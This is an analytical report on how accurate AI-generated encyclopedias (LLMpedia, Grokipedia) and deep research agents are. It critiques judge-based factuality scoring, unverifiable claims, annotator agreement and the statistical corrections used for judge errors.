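On the shared subjects, the program checked all three models against the same Wikipedia articles, so gaps in Wikipedia can't by themselves explain why Llama scored 9.5 points below gpt-5-mini. Article length doesn't explain the difference either, since Llama's articles are slightly shorter on average. Llama has both the lowest precision and the most unverifiable claims, which suggests that more of its claims are made up. If unverifiable claims were mostly true but obscure facts, the model with the most factual knowledge should produce the most of them. This pattern isn't proof, because Llama's articles might also contain different kinds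 of facts.

### How many unverifiable claims are true?

The audit gives no direct information about whether unverifiable claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski are therefore right to say, in the abstract of the September paper, that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention. They contradict this later in the paper, where they say that the model does not make more false claims at greater distances and that the evidence simply does not cover what the model knows.

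High precision among decided claims does not show that the articles as a whole are accurate, because these claims are not a random sample. Facts that appear in Wikipedia are likely to have appeared often in the model's training data, so the model should know them better. Invented details also tend to be classed as unverifiable, as Julia Faye's role in *Cleopatra* would be, because sources rarely mention what did not happen.

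The benchmark *HalluLens* counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations, which would give gpt-5-mini a rate of 31.7% instead of 1.2%. Counting them this way is probably too harsh, since people checking the benchmark's verdicts found Wikipedia evidence that its search had missed.

If q is the share of unverifiable claims that are true, and the judge and Wikipedia make no mistakes, then the share of all claims that are true is 68.4% + q × 30.5%:

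| Share of unverifiable claims that are true (q) | Share of all claims that are true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.9% |
| 97%, as for decided claims | 98.0% |
| 50% | 83.7% |
| 25% | 76.0% |
| 0% | 68.4% |

Several studies suggest that a thorough search would confirm many of the unverifiable claims. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web documents about a subject contain only 41% of the information in 200, and LLMpedia's judge receives at most three pages. A newer version of GPTKB also supports a high value of q. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes how it was built from GPT-5.1's memory, again starting with Bush. Wikidata has no entry for 36.8% of the subjects in this version. Yet when people checked a sample of 200 items against the web, they found 94.5% of the facts true and 2.0% false, according to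 *GPTKB 2.0* (2026). They could also verify that 96% of the subjects exist.

The same paper shows that an automatic judge can fail to confirm a true fact when it isn't clear what the subject is. The judge rated 92.8% of facts true when given a short description of each subject, but only 80% without one. A description distinguishes, for example, Munich the city from *Munich* the film. LLMpedia searches by name alone and can merge two places called Dresden into one article, so some of its unverifiable claims may be true of a namesake.

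*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) checked facts from GPT-4.1 in an earlier version of GPTKB by searching for both parts of each fact, such as a person and an employer. About 75% were true. This share did not fall with distance from the starting subject, even though fewer of the distant subjects were in Wikidata. LLMpedia's decline might therefore be smaller if its program searched for each claim.

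However, Ghosh and colleagues also examined 50 facts that they could not verify as correct, and 32 of them (64%) were wrong about a real subject. One was that William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, is the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. If 64% of LLMpedia's refuted and unverifiable claims were also false, about 20% of all its claims would be false instead of 1.2%. This is only an illustration, because Ghosh and colleagues used a different model, prompt and search from LLMpedia's.

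There is also evidence that models are less accurate on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), the factuality score of a Llama model fell from 0.58 for well-known rivers to 0.25 for obscure ones, and from 0.72 to 0.43 for disasters. Adding more evidence raised some scores for obscure subjects, so missing evidence explains part of the decline. But the models also made larger relative errors on the lengths of less popular rivers. Gaps in the reference can't explain that result, because measuring an error requires a known length. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks about concepts that don't exist, found that models respond to them much as they do to rare real concepts.

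q is therefore uncertain, and the results for GPT-5.1 may be too favourable to apply to a smaller model that has to fill 716 words. To find out, people would have to research a sample of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims one by one, using any sources they liked.

### An earlier test on subjects without Wikipedia pages

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) did a similar check on about 7,900 subjects named in real conversations with chatbots, including products, companies and people. About half had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote a paragraph on each subject, and a version of FActScore checked the claims against up to ten web pages per subject. The average share of claims supported by those pages ranged from 75% for Mistral-7B to 93% for Claude 3 Haiku.

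Zhao and colleagues compared eight of the models on subjects with and without Wikipedia pages, and all eight scored lower on those without. They used a strict score, which counts an answer as correct only if every claim in it is supported. Subjects with a Wikipedia page also had that page as evidence, so the gap could again be partly due to having less evidence for the other subjects.

Checking by hand helps to separate the two causes. For 50 subjects, Zhao and colleagues reviewed every claim by three models that their program had marked as unsupported. Depending on the model, 19% to 27% of these claims were not real mistakes. Similarly, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims and could confirm only three. If this pattern held for LLMpedia, q would be around 25% or lower, far from the nearly 100% that Saeed and Razniewski's reading requires. But the models in both tests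 are much older than gpt-5-mini. Zhao and colleagues' program also had more web pages to search than LLMpedia's, so a claim that it failed to confirm was more likely to be false.

The models could also decline to answer, unlike those in LLMpedia. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported share but answered only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. On the 5,891 subjects that all of the top five models answered, GPT-4o had the highest supported share, at 95.1% compared with Haiku's 93.7%. GPT-4o averaged only 92.3% across all the subjects it answered, so it did worse on those that at least one of the other four had declined.

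### The comparison with MMLU

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores of over 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. They argue that such tests overstate models' reliability because they cover only what their writers thought to ask. The concern is reasonable, since an encyclopedia covers many subjects that no test includes, but the gap of more than 21 points is not a good measure of the problem.

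Each MMLU question includes the answer its writers consider correct among the options, so a model can find it by elimination or luck. A model writing an encyclopedia article has to produce facts without options, but it can choose which facts to mention. The scoring also differs, because MMLU has no unverifiable answers. Precision among decided claims excludes unverifiable claims, so it is more comparable to an MMLU score than the supported share is. This precision is 97.1%, higher than the MMLU scores, but it covers only claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute.

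The comparison also conflicts with Saeed and Razniewski's own explanation of the gap as "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". Many of the unverifiable claims would have to be false for the gap to show that MMLU overstates gpt-5-mini's reliability. If most are true, the model's articles are about as accurate as its MMLU score would suggest, or more so, and the 68.4% mainly reflects gaps in Wikipedia.

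## LLMpedia and Grokipedia scored twice on the same subjects

Scoring a second encyclopedia on the same subjects makes LLMpedia's results easier to interpret, because the same gaps in Wikipedia affect both. Saeed and Razniewski reported this comparison with Grokipedia in the first version of their paper, in March 2026, and in a later revision. LLMpedia scored better both times, although its articles share much less wording with Wikipedia than Grokipedia's do. But Grokipedia's false-claim rate was 20.3% in the first version and 1.8% in the revision.

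### A thousand much-edited titles

Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the most-edited titles on English Wikipedia that Grokipedia also covers. They had gpt-5-mini write an article on each from memory, with the same settings as in the million-article run. They downloaded Grokipedia's articles on 24 February 2026, a few weeks before the apparent mass rewrite of the site. They then scored both sets of articles in the same way as the random sample. These are the revised results:

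| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, Wikipedia evidence | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted, Wikipedia evidence | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable, Wikipedia evidence | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Supported, web evidence | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted, web evidence | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable, web evidence | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| TF-IDF cosine with Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| 3-gram overlap with Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.079 |
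| Embedding similarity to Wikipedia | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Checked against Wikipedia, LLMpedia's share of supported claims is 6.9 points higher than Grokipedia's. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Checked against web evidence, the lead is 2.9 points, with an interval of about 0 to 6 that would be wider if some subjects had no usable web page. The false-claim rates differ by about one point on either kind of evidence, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.5 points for Wikipedia. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge.

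The standard deviations also suggest that something went wrong with a minority of the subjects. If every LLMpedia claim had the same 86% chance of support, the supported shares of ten-claim articles would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, but the actual figure is 28.9. A spread that wide would fit if the judge could confirm almost nothing in perhaps one in ten articles and nearly everything in the rest. It is odd for Wikipedia to have so little on some of its most-edited subjects. One possible cause is that heavily edited pages include lists, which have little prose to check claims against. Yasseri and Mohammadi removed lists from their sample, but Saeed and Razniewski do not mention doing so. Grokipedia's scores have a similar spread, and a poor reference text would lower both encyclopedias' scores, so the comparison could be sound even if both supported shares are too low.

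The choice of titles also favours subjects that Grok had rewritten. Yasseri and Mohammadi point out that heavily edited articles tend to be controversial, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found less similarity to Wikipedia on controversial subjects. In fact, the sample can contain hardly any copies. An article copied from Wikipedia would share nearly all its 3-grams with the original, but Grokipedia's overlap here averages 0.079 with a standard deviation of 0.053. More than a handful of near-copies among the thousand articles would have made the spread larger. The scores are therefore evidence about Grok's own writing on famous subjects, but provide little evidence about the many shorter articles that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia.

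### Nine in ten refutations disappeared

The two versions of the paper give these results for the same test against Wikipedia:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia's false-claim rate | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| LLMpedia's false-claim rate | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Grokipedia's rate divided by LLMpedia's | 2.42 | 2.25 |
| Grokipedia's precision among decided claims | 76.7% | 97.3% |
| Grokipedia's TF-IDF cosine with Wikipedia | 0.492 | 0.493 |

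Grokipedia's TF-IDF cosine, which is computed without a judge, hardly changed, so the articles were probably the same both times and only the scoring differed.

In the first version, one in five of Grokipedia's claims about famous subjects was refuted, compared with about one in 55 in the revision. LLMpedia's rate fell from one in 12 to one in 125. Because both encyclopedias lost about nine tenths of their refutations, Grokipedia's rate is still a little over twice LLMpedia's. The revision therefore doesn't change which one contradicts Wikipedia more often, but it lowers the estimate of how often each does so by a factor of about ten.

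### Claims that the evidence doesn't mention

The main known change is a rule in the judge's instructions. In the revision, Saeed and Razniewski tell the judge that missing evidence never refutes a claim. To refute a claim, the evidence must contain a positive statement that is logically incompatible with it. In one of the prompt's three examples, the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced a school's curriculum and the evidence doesn't mention the Bauhaus, so the right verdict is "unverifiable".

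Saeed and Razniewski explain that a judge without this rule confuses "does not mention" with "refutes", which inflates the false-claim rate. Wikipedia contradicts one of the ten claims in the invented article on the Tarnhill Observatory and doesn't mention two others. A judge that treats all three as refuted reports a false-claim rate of 30%, while one that follows the rule reports 10%. The supported share is 70% either way, but the rule raises precision among decided claims from 70% to 87.5%.

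The program's separate check for phrases such as "does not mention" can't account for the drop, because it changed only 2.3% of refuted verdicts. If the new instructions caused the drop, they did so by changing the judge's initial verdicts.

They probably explain a large part of it, but the rule alone cannot explain all the changes in the scores. If it had only moved Grokipedia's claims from refuted to unverifiable, the first version would also have had 79.1% of claims supported, with 20.3% refuted and almost none unverifiable. Precision among decided claims would then have been about 80%, but the first version reports 76.7%. A supported share of around 67% would fit that figure better, since 67 ÷ (67 + 20.3) is 76.7%. This estimate is rough because the paper averages precision article by article, but it suggests that many claims also moved into the supported group. A looser reading of "supported",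 fuller evidence or a fresh extraction of claims could have caused that.

The results for the random sample of LLMpedia articles also changed. In the first version, whose figures are on Saeed and Razniewski's project page, the supported share was 74.7% for subjects in Wikipedia and 63.2% for subjects checked only on the web. In the revision, it was 68.4% and 57.6%. A rule about refutation should not affect the supported share. The proportion of subjects with a Wikipedia article also fell, from 61% to 56.7%. No instruction to the judge can affect that proportion, so either the sample or the method of finding Wikipedia articles must also have changed.

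Giving the judge the same claims and evidence under each set of instructions would isolate the rule's effect. Saeed and Razniewski report no such test, so it is unknown how much of the drop the rule caused.

The rule is reasonable, but it limits what a low false-claim rate can mean. When the judge refutes a claim, it has to choose one of twelve error types, including "fabricated entity" for things that don't exist. It can seldom use that label under the rule, because reference works have no entry for an invented person or treaty.

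### A trial that seems to have kept its old scores

Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski tested eight combinations of settings, scoring 500 articles for each. The combination they chose gave a higher share of refuted claims (4.5%) and a lower share of unverifiable ones (6.0%) than the main audit did at a similar distance from Vannevar Bush.

The trial appears to have been judged without the new rule. Its results are identical in both versions of the paper, even though, according to an appendix to the revision, the new prompt produced all the reported results. If Saeed and Razniewski had rescored the trial, at least some of the figures should have changed. Moving nine tenths of the trial's refutations to "unverifiable", in line with the drop on the thousand titles, would give about 0.5% refuted and 10% unverifiable, much closer to the main audit's 1% and 14% to 19%.

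This matters because the trial supports two conclusions about how to write such an encyclopedia. One is that letting gpt-5-mini reason for longer makes its articles less accurate. With the chosen settings, more reasoning raised the false-claim rate from 4.5% to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to speculative detail. But a model that reasons for longer may also add correct details that Wikipedia lacks, and a judge without the new rule could have marked those as refuted. Wikipedia did confirm less of the text, with the supported share falling from 89.5% to 84.6%, but the articles would need to be rescored to find out whether more of it was false.

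The other conclusion is that having the model first list facts it is confident about isn't worthwhile, because it would raise precision by only 1.6 points. Precision depends directly on the number of refutations, so that gain could also change.

### How well one person agreed with the judge

To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable. The annotator agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts (87.9%), 27 of the refuted ones (81.8%) and 31 of the unverifiable ones (93.9%).

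The paper also reports that the annotator classed 37 of the 99 claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as unverifiable. These totals conflict with the annotator agreeing with 27 refutations, since at least 27 claims would then be classed as refuted. The simplest explanation is that the annotator agreed with only 24 of the 33 refutations (72.7%) and never changed another verdict to "refuted", but the totals could also be wrong.

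A smaller check of 30 verdicts on web evidence, ten of each kind, has a similar problem. The paper reports 93.3% agreement on the supported verdicts, but the agreement rate for ten claims can only be a multiple of 10%. The overall agreement of 84.4% isn't a possible share of 30 claims either. It is the average of the rates for the three kinds of verdict, so the error in the supported rate affects it too.

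Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator counted 37 supported claims where the judge had 33. This would be reassuring if the three verdicts were equally common in LLMpedia, but they are far from it. The annotator's results need reweighting to match the random sample:

| Judge's verdict | Share of random sample | Annotator agreed | What one checked claim represents |
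|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4% | 29 of 33 | 2.1 points |
| Refuted | 1.2% | 27 of 33 | 0.04 points |
| Unverifiable | 30.5% | 31 of 33 | 0.9 points |

The last column divides each share by 33. The annotator rejected four supported verdicts, which takes about 8.3 points off the supported share. Even if all the rejected refuted and unverifiable verdicts should have been "supported", they would add back only 2.1 points. The supported share would therefore fall from 68.4% to about 62%, whereas the unweighted totals point to a rise. With so few claims, the real correction could easily be several points larger or smaller.

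The false-claim rate is even more fragile. If one of the 33 supported verdicts was really a refutation, the rate for the random sample would rise by 2.1 points, more than the reported rate of 1.2%. The paper doesn't say which verdict the annotator preferred for the four rejected claims. If the repair suggested above is right, all four became unverifiable and none became refuted. But even with no refutations found among the 33, it's possible that up to about 9% of all supported claims should have been marked refuted, which would add six points to the rate.

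The public audit's totals show the same imbalance. *Factuality Evaluation*, a page on LLMpedia's website, lists 17,224 supported verdicts and 254 refuted ones across the Wikipedia and web checks combined. If only 1.5% of the supported verdicts should have been refuted, the judge would have missed about as many refutations as it found.

The agreement was probably also higher because the annotator saw each verdict before answering whether it was right, and people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether products recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, used a form with the same flaw and lists it as a limitation. Saeed and Razniewski used one annotator for each claim, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The annotator also had only the evidence that the judge had, so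 they could not notice when the program had fetched the wrong page.

All 129 claims the annotator reviewed came from LLMpedia's own articles. The lack of Grokipedia claims is the review's most important gap for comparing the two encyclopedias. Saeed and Razniewski mention one further check, in which FActScore gave a supported share of 89.8%, but it covered a single article.

### The standard correction for a judge's errors

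A formula can correct the rate a judge reports when the judge makes known kinds of mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which claims people should label.

Applied to refutations, the formula has four quantities:

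- t is the true share of claims that the evidence contradicts.
- p is the share that the judge marks as refuted.
- a is the sensitivity, the share of contradicted claims that the judge marks as refuted.
- b is the specificity, the share of all other claims that it correctly leaves alone.

The judge's refutations consist of the contradictions it catches and its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation and solves it for the true share:

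p = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

t = (p + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

If the evidence contradicts 30 of 1,000 claims, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% catches 24 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.3% of the other 970, or about three claims, it reports a rate of 2.7%. The formula gives (0.027 − 0.003) ÷ (0.8 − 0.003), which is the correct rate of 3%.

LLMpedia's human check gives some idea of the false alarms. The annotator rejected between six and nine of the 33 refutations, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. Since refutations make up 1.2% of the random sample, false alarms come to between 0.2% and 0.3% of all claims. The check says almost nothing about sensitivity, because that depends on how many contradictions the judge overlooked among the supported and unverifiable claims. Here is what the formula does to the revised false-claim rates under different assumptions:

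| Sensitivity | False alarms | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0% | 1.3% |

Grokipedia has the higher rate in every row, but the ratio between the two depends on how often the judge raises false alarms. The ratio is 2.25 with no false alarms, whatever the judge's sensitivity, and 3 with false alarms on 0.3% of claims. At 0.8%, all of LLMpedia's refutations could be false alarms, so the ratio is undefined. This comparison also depends on the judge having the same error rates for both encyclopedias. If it raised false alarms on 1.3% of Grokipedia's claims and 0.3% of LLMpedia's, the two would have the same true rate.

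The formula becomes unreliable when the reported rate is close to zero or when people have labelled too few claims. In the catalogue study, it left the order of the Amazon catalogues unchanged. But on MovieLens, a film database, the estimate of specificity rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a set of conversations in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the right number from a reported rate of zero. LLMpedia's 0.8% is close enough to zero that small errors in the false-alarm rate would greatly change the corrected rate.

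A weak judge also makes the corrected rate less reliable, because the rate is a fraction whose denominator, a + b − 1, is small when the judge can hardly tell the two kinds of claims apart. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) examines a judge with a denominator of about 0.44, which more than doubles any error in the reported rate. The study also finds that the formula works well when the labelled claims contain a different mix of right and wrong answers from the claims under test. This is useful here because LLMpedia's random sample and the thousand famous titles have very different mixes.

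Even then, the judge has to make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of texts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) presents an alternative, PPI++, that avoids this assumption by having people label some claims from each system. In its simplest form, it starts with the share of labelled claims that people found refuted, adds the share of all claims that the judge found refuted, and subtracts the judge's share for the labelled claims. If people found 3% of the labelled Grokipedia claims refuted, and the judge found 2% of those and 1.8% of all Grokipedia claims refuted, the estimate would be 3 + 1.8 − 2 = 2.8%. PPI++ also multiplies the adjustment from the judge's two figures by a factor chosen to reduce random error.

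Either method would need far more human labels than Saeed and Razniewski collected. To show that less than 1% of the supported verdicts are hidden refutations, people would have to check about 300 supported claims and find no refutations. A fair comparison would need that many from each encyclopedia.

### Ten claims from articles of very different lengths

The judge extracted up to ten claims from each article, about one per 200 words of LLMpedia and one per 740 words of Grokipedia, so the sample covers a much smaller part of Grokipedia's text. The effect on the scores depends on where the claims come from. If the judge mostly picks basic facts from the opening, Grokipedia's score would be too high, because the judge skips the long later sections, and Min and colleagues found that later claims in AI-written biographies were less often supported. If the judge picks details from all over the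 article, Grokipedia's longer articles have room for more obscure ones, which Wikipedia is less likely to contain. A smaller share of Grokipedia's claims would then be supported, even if it had no more errors.

The results give some support to the second effect. Wikipedia's articles on these subjects average 4,105 words, so Grokipedia's articles are much longer than the text used to check them, and LLMpedia's are about half as long. A longer article is bound to contain more that the reference leaves out. This explains most of LLMpedia's lead on Wikipedia evidence, since 5.8 of the 6.9 points are a difference in unverifiable claims. On web evidence, where Wikipedia's omissions matter less, that difference shrinks to 1.9 points. The false-claim rates are harder to explain by length alone, because Grokipedia's rate is more than twice LLMpedia's on both kinds of evidence.

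The paper's percentages don't measure how many supported and refuted claims a reader encounters in a whole article, which also depends on its length. If both encyclopedias make one claim every 20 words and the sampled claims are typical, a Grokipedia article has about 370 claims, with 290 supported and six or seven refuted. An LLMpedia article has about 100 claims, with 87 supported and one refuted. Grokipedia's reader therefore gets about eight times as many refuted claims, but also more than three times as many supported ones.

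### A model that learned from Wikipedia

Saeed and Razniewski describe LLMpedia's articles as structurally independent of Wikipedia. The wording does differ, but gpt-5-mini was almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, whose most-edited articles cover subjects that other websites also discuss constantly. A model can memorise a fact from Wikipedia and reword it, which lowers the TF-IDF cosine without making the fact any more independent. Embedding similarity, which is less sensitive to wording, is nearly the same for LLMpedia and Grokipedia.

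The thousand titles therefore favour a model that writes from memory. On the random sample, where most subjects are obscure, the same model's supported share was 17.6 points lower. Nobody has scored Grokipedia and LLMpedia together on obscure subjects, where looking things up should help more. The result for famous subjects might not hold there, and could even reverse.

The test also compares two whole systems, not just two ways of writing. Grok and gpt-5-mini are different models, and xAI has not published how it builds Grokipedia's articles. Saeed and Razniewski infer that Grokipedia looks things up, partly because one published article contains leftover text from calls to its internal tools. They blame its errors on poor handling of people with the same name, and show an article that blends three men called Martin Schmidt into one. Such mistakes are serious, but they probably don't explain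 the result on the thousand titles, because few of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects are people a program would easily confuse with someone else, and LLMpedia can also confuse namesakes.

Saeed and Razniewski were also testing their own encyclopedia. They chose the titles, the judge and the instructions, and rewrote the instructions after publishing a first set of results. The new rule helped both encyclopedias by about the same factor, so there is no sign that they chose it to favour LLMpedia. OpenAI made both the judge and the model that wrote LLMpedia's articles, and a judge may find it easier to extract and confirm claims written in a style like its own. The catalogue study reports a similar overlap, with a judge from the same company as one of the four models it assessed. Rerunning the test with a judge from another company would take little work, because Saeed and Razniewski have published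 their articles, prompts and verdicts.

### Closeness to Wikipedia does not imply accuracy

Saeed and Razniewski conclude from the comparison that similarity to Wikipedia's wording does not make an article accurate. They use the term "retrieval trap" for the mistake of assuming that it does. The warning holds even without their experiment, because a wrong date barely lowers a text's overlap with the original.

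The experiment adds a real example in which the encyclopedia with about twice the TF-IDF cosine has the lower share of supported claims. This is surprising because both scores use Wikipedia as the reference. Unless the judge's errors created the difference, this example refutes the idea that the encyclopedia more similar to Wikipedia must be the more accurate one.

Comparing two systems isn't enough to show that similarity to Wikipedia harms accuracy, or even that the two are unrelated. Any other difference between the systems, such as length, model or method, can't be separated from the difference in overlap. Adding a third system can reverse the pattern. For example, an exact copy of Wikipedia would have a cosine of 1 and a supported share of 100%, so the most similar encyclopedia would also score highest. Grokipedia contained many near-copies of Wikipedia articles at its launch, but the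 thousand titles include almost none.

Within Grokipedia, passages that stay close to Wikipedia may well be better supported. Elon Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact looked at passages where Grokipedia's wording differs from Wikipedia's. It found new material that the citations didn't support, material with no references, and misleading or opinionated claims. PolitiFact didn't measure how common these problems are, but its findings point in the opposite direction from the comparison between LLMpedia and Grokipedia.

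Both patterns could hold if Grok's additions make its articles worse than the Wikipedia text they started from, while gpt-5-mini writes shorter and safer articles in its own words. Saeed and Razniewski report only averages, but each of the thousand Grokipedia articles has its own cosine similarity and supported share. Anyone with the data could test the explanation for Grokipedia by checking whether the articles closer to Wikipedia have a larger share of their claims confirmed.

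## Research agents compared with new Wikipedia Good Articles

A model trained on Wikipedia has an advantage when researchers check its articles against Wikipedia. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang and colleagues reduce this advantage by using Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data. They tested eleven deep research agents, which are language models that search the web in many steps and write up what they find, usually with citations. The agents wrote about the same subjects without consulting Wikipedia. On average, the best agent's articles contained 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. That figure measures omissions and is a poor guide to how much the agents got wrong.

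### A hundred new articles

Wikipedia articles earn the "Good Article" rating by passing a review. The criteria include clear writing, neutrality, broad coverage and a citation for anything readers could reasonably challenge. Wang and colleagues found 304 Good Articles among pages created between 1 March and 1 December 2025. They ranked these by number of reference links and depth of structure, dropped simple lists and kept 100, on subjects from warfare to video games.

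A new article can be about an old subject. For example, one of the hundred articles is "Parasitic ant". Biologists were studying parasitic ants long before 2025, so the models may have read some of the research in training. Because of the articles' dates, a model can't recite Wikipedia's text, but it may still know many of the facts without searching.

The selection of articles also makes low scores more likely. Articles with many references tend to be detailed, and a subject that had no Wikipedia article until 2025 is probably recent or obscure.

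### Why fact coverage measures completeness

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, splits each Wikipedia article into facts and each agent's article into claims paired with citations. For every Wikipedia fact, a program picks the ten most relevant claims from the agent's article, and the model decides whether any of them confirms the fact. In a separate check, it compares each of the agent's claims with the page cited for it. This gives two scores:

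- Fact coverage = Wikipedia facts that the agent's article confirms ÷ all facts in the Wikipedia article
- Citation support = the agent's claims that their cited pages confirm ÷ all the agent's claims with a citation

Citation support is the share of claims that the cited pages support. Wang and colleagues present fact coverage as factual accuracy relative to Wikipedia, but it is calculated only over Wikipedia's facts. Other claims in the agent's article don't affect the score, whether true or false. A Wikipedia fact scores zero whether the agent's article omits it or contradicts it.

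Suppose Wikipedia has a new article about a railway tunnel with 100 facts, all correct, and two agents write their own versions:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that match a Wikipedia fact | 20 | 40 |
| True claims that Wikipedia lacks | 30 | 0 |
| False claims about things Wikipedia doesn't mention | 0 | 30 |
| Fact coverage | 20% | 40% |
| Share of claims that are true | 100% | 57% |

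The first article has no errors and half the fact coverage of the second, in which three claims out of seven are false.

Fact coverage also counts every fact equally. On parasitic ants, all the agents included the general definitions but missed precise figures such as numbers of genes. Those omissions would matter little to a reader who wants to know what a parasitic ant is.

### Results

| Agent | Fact coverage | Citation support | Contradict Wikipedia | Contradict cited page | Cite the forbidden article |
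|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 41.7% | 7.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 29.2% | 28.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | 67.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 23.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.1% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao | 23.0% | 37.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Tongyi | 22.7% | – | 9.9% | – | – |
| Qwen 3 Max | 22.2% | 61.4% | 10.4% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 67.6% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
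| Grok | 20.7% | 60.6% | 11.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 7.3% | 24.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Deep Researcher | 5.6% | – | 10.0% | – | – |

The last three columns are shares of the agent's claims. LangChain is a framework that can run different models as research agents. Tongyi and Deep Researcher have gaps because they often failed to format their citations properly.

Some agents' articles were often judged better than Wikipedia's even though they covered few of the same facts. Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each agent's article with Wikipedia's on 39 writing criteria and pick a winner for each. Gemini 3 Pro's articles won 58% of these comparisons overall and 67% of those on breadth, though they covered only 29% of Wikipedia's facts. A Google model may favor another Google model's writing, but LangChain with GPT-5 also won 60% of its comparisons on breadth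 while covering 21% of the facts. An article can apparently cover the main aspects of a subject and still omit most of the details that Wikipedia's editors chose.

### Pairing claims with citations

The citation check resembles the one that FutureHouse's graders did by hand for WikiCrow, except that a model has to work out which claims each citation covers. The model is instructed to pair each claim with the nearest citation after it, even if that comes several sentences later. If an article has a single citation at the end, the model will attribute everything before it to that page, and most of the claims will fail. This probably explains why LangChain scored 7.3% with GPT-4.1, which rarely cited anything. It scored 67.6% with GPT-5, which cited sources for nearly everything.

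The program also can't read pages behind a paywall. Wang and colleagues therefore treat citation support as a supplementary measure, which seems right.

Other tests produce quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. It also notes that existing benchmarks of this kind don't check whether the cited web addresses exist. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that first discards sentences that need no citation, so that agents aren't penalised for leaving them unsourced. It is hard to say whether 57% for OpenAI's agent is bad without knowing scoring rules like these.

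### What the two conflict rates can show

Between 7.6% and 24.7% of the agents' claims contradicted Wikipedia, but only 2.9% to 6.9% contradicted the pages the agents cited. Wang and colleagues call these contradictions "explicit falsehoods". They take a high rate of contradiction with cited pages as a sign that the model invented claims, and a high rate with Wikipedia as a sign that it invented claims or used unreliable sources. The second interpretation assumes that Wikipedia is right whenever it disagrees with an agent, and nobody checked the disputed claims to see whether it was.

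Out of every 100 claims by OpenAI's agent, about nine contradicted Wikipedia and four contradicted the cited page. If both rates cover the same claims, at least five contradicted Wikipedia without contradicting their own source. The agent may have copied these five correctly from sources that disagree with Wikipedia, but it could also have made them up. The cited pages supported only 57 of the 100 claims and contradicted four, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 39, which could include all five.

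Even when the cited page supports the claim, the page may be wrong, or Wikipedia may be, since a review doesn't catch every error. Both can also be right. If an early report of a flood gives 12 deaths and a later one gives 15, each figure was correct for its date, but sentences that omit the dates seem to contradict each other. This could happen often with recent events.

The judge may also report contradictions where there are none. LLMpedia's false-claim rate dropped after Saeed and Razniewski revised their scoring, and much of that drop probably occurred because the earlier scoring had confused missing evidence with contradiction. Wang and colleagues allow their judge to answer that the evidence is insufficient, but they don't report how reliably it does so.

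LangChain with GPT-4.1 has the highest rate of conflict with Wikipedia and the lowest rate of conflict with its own sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have retrieved wrong information and reported it faithfully. That is a generous reading of the low source-conflict rate, because an agent that seldom cites relevant pages will also seldom contradict them. The cited pages supported 7% of its claims, contradicted 3%, and neither supported nor contradicted about 90%.

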